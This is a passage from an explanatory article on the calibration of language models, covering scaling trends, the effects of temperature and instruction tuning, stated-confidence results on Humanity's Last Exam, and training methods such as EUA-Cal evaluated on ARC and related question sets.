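With an exponent of −0.13, a model ten times as large has 26% less calibration error. With an exponent of −0.10, reducing the error by 90% would require ten billion times the scale. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three kinds of text are too few to firmly establish the link between $\alpha$ and the exponents.

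They suspect that the newer families do better because developers changed the mixture of training data, especially by adding a late stage of training on higher-quality, less diverse text. That would be evidence against the idea that more variety improves calibration. But most of these developers have not published their training details, and a proper test would vary only the mixture.

Current models still write long, coherent texts because developers lower the entropy in other ways. In Cao and colleagues' tests, a temperature below 1 and instruction tuning (further training to follow users' requests) each reduced entropy but raised the loss on human text, which means the model covers less of the variety in what people write. Among the largest models, instruction tuning pushed entropy below the loss, replacing underconfidence with overconfidence.

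Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their method changes the probability of each candidate token $v$ to

$$\tilde p(v) \propto \hat p(v)^{1+a}\, e^{-a H(v)}$$

where $H(v)$ is the entropy of the rest of the text if the model chooses $v$, and $a$ is a fitted number. When $a$ is positive, tokens that lead into uncertain text lose probability. If another network can predict $H$ accurately, the method brings entropy close to the loss without raising the loss. It would need a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token, so it is not practical.

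### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Calibration tests of the newest models mostly use stated confidence. *Humanity's Last Exam*, which Scale Labs created with the Center for AI Safety, has 2,500 very difficult questions on dozens of academic subjects. Each model answers the questions and estimates its confidence in each answer, and the organisers use these results to calculate an RMS calibration error. At the launch in early 2025, accuracy was below 10% and calibration errors were above 80%. According to The Decoder, Google's Gemini Thinking had the largest error, at 93.9%.

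Errors have since fallen considerably. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, April 2025) already reported significantly lower errors for those two models. In late 2026, nine of the ten most accurate models on the leaderboard had a calibration figure, and these averaged 44%.

Much of this decline would have happened even if the models' confidence had not changed. A model that always reports 100% confidence has a calibration error equal to its error rate, so its calibration error falls from 95% to 45% as its accuracy rises from 5% to 55%. The table compares the measured calibration errors with those of such a model. The named models and their February 2026 figures come from an encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, and the last three rows come from Scale Labs' leaderboard in late 2026.

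| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 94% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% | 92% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |
| Third on the leaderboard | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
| Second on the leaderboard | 46.5% | 20% | 54% |
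| First on the leaderboard | 54.8% | 39% | 45% |

The most accurate model was only slightly better calibrated than if it had reported 100% confidence in every answer. The models in second and third place had almost the same accuracy, but one had two and a half times the calibration error of the other. Another model on the leaderboard had a calibration error of 34% and an accuracy of only 20.3%. Good calibration on this exam is therefore possible to a degree, but greater knowledge does not guarantee it.

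The organisers accepted a question for review only if several leading models of the time failed it, which exaggerates overconfidence. A perfectly calibrated model that answered 1,000 questions with 80% confidence would get about 200 wrong, and on those 200 alone it would have 80% confidence and no correct answers. The organisers did not use newer models to select questions, so the absence of this effect may explain some of those models' improvement. Mistakes in the answer key also make models look overconfident. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's team partly replicated the finding.

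The exam shows that very broad training has not prevented severe overconfidence on unusual questions. But it too can't separate the effects of broad pretraining from those of later training, because the leaderboard has no base models with the same pretraining.

### Training for calibration and testing on new questions

Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that large language models must be taught to know what they don't know. One way to do this is to train a model to predict whether it will answer a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues added an output that estimates this probability from the question alone, and trained it on how often the model's sampled answers to each question were right.

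After training on trivia alone, the new output could also separate arithmetic, programming and story-completion questions that the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities on these tasks were poorly calibrated. Probes trained on trivia and mathematics together had a similar weakness in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, as they helped reliably only on related questions. Kadavath and colleagues also trained a version on all four kinds of question, but testing it on new questions of the same four kinds provides little evidence about transfer.

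The estimates did rise when the prompt included useful information that the training questions lacked, such as a text containing the answer or a hint for a mathematics problem. In another test, two models of similar ability had different pretraining data, and each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's. The estimates therefore depended partly on what the model itself knew, as well as on how hard a question is in general.

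A different approach tries to keep the calibration that a model has early in training. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that image classifiers and language models were best calibrated at an early stage of training or fine-tuning. Further training added a little accuracy and a lot of overconfidence. Their method, EUA-Cal, saves the early version of the model and then trains with the loss

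$$\text{cross-entropy} + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{early}} \,\|\, p) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

$p$ is the current prediction and $p_{\text{early}}$ is the early model's prediction for the same example. The third distribution, $q$, depends on how closely the example's internal features in the early model resemble the average features of each class. Suppose $p_{\text{early}}$ and $q$ both give the correct answer a probability of 0.8, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.2. Cross-entropy alone would push the probability towards 1, but this loss is lowest at (1 + 0.16 + 0.16)/1.4, or about 0.94. This limit doesn't apply to examples on which the early model was already certain. Label smoothing, by contrast, lowers the target equally for every example.

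Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and tested it on three other sets as well:

| Test questions | ECE, usual loss | ECE, EUA-Cal | Accuracy, usual loss | Accuracy, EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (familiar) | 6.54% | 1.67% | 92.81% | 92.72% |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.25% | 9.25% | 79.81% | 77.59% |
| SciQ | 6.72% | 2.50% | 92.43% | 92.17% |
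| CommonsenseQA | 25.42% | 12.48% | 72.07% | 73.11% |

EUA-Cal roughly halved calibration error on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA and reduced it further on SciQ. It made the model less accurate on ARC-Challenge, so the improvement there came entirely from lower confidence. The comparison did not include temperature scaling, which might have achieved part of the gain with much less effort.

The results also complicate the account of cross-entropy in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Llama3-8B became overconfident even though its usual fine-tuning used cross-entropy, while the Mistral model stayed fairly well calibrated with the same kind of loss. The likely reason is overfitting to a small question set, since the guarantee concerns the loss on new data. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ARC-Challenge itself with the usual loss, its ECE on new questions from that set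 was still 17.24%, so distribution shift was not the main cause there. With EUA-Cal, the ECE was 3.60%, or 9.71% when a later, more accurate version of the model replaced the early one.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned each of these models on a single question set, so whether combining several sets would slow the overfitting remains open.
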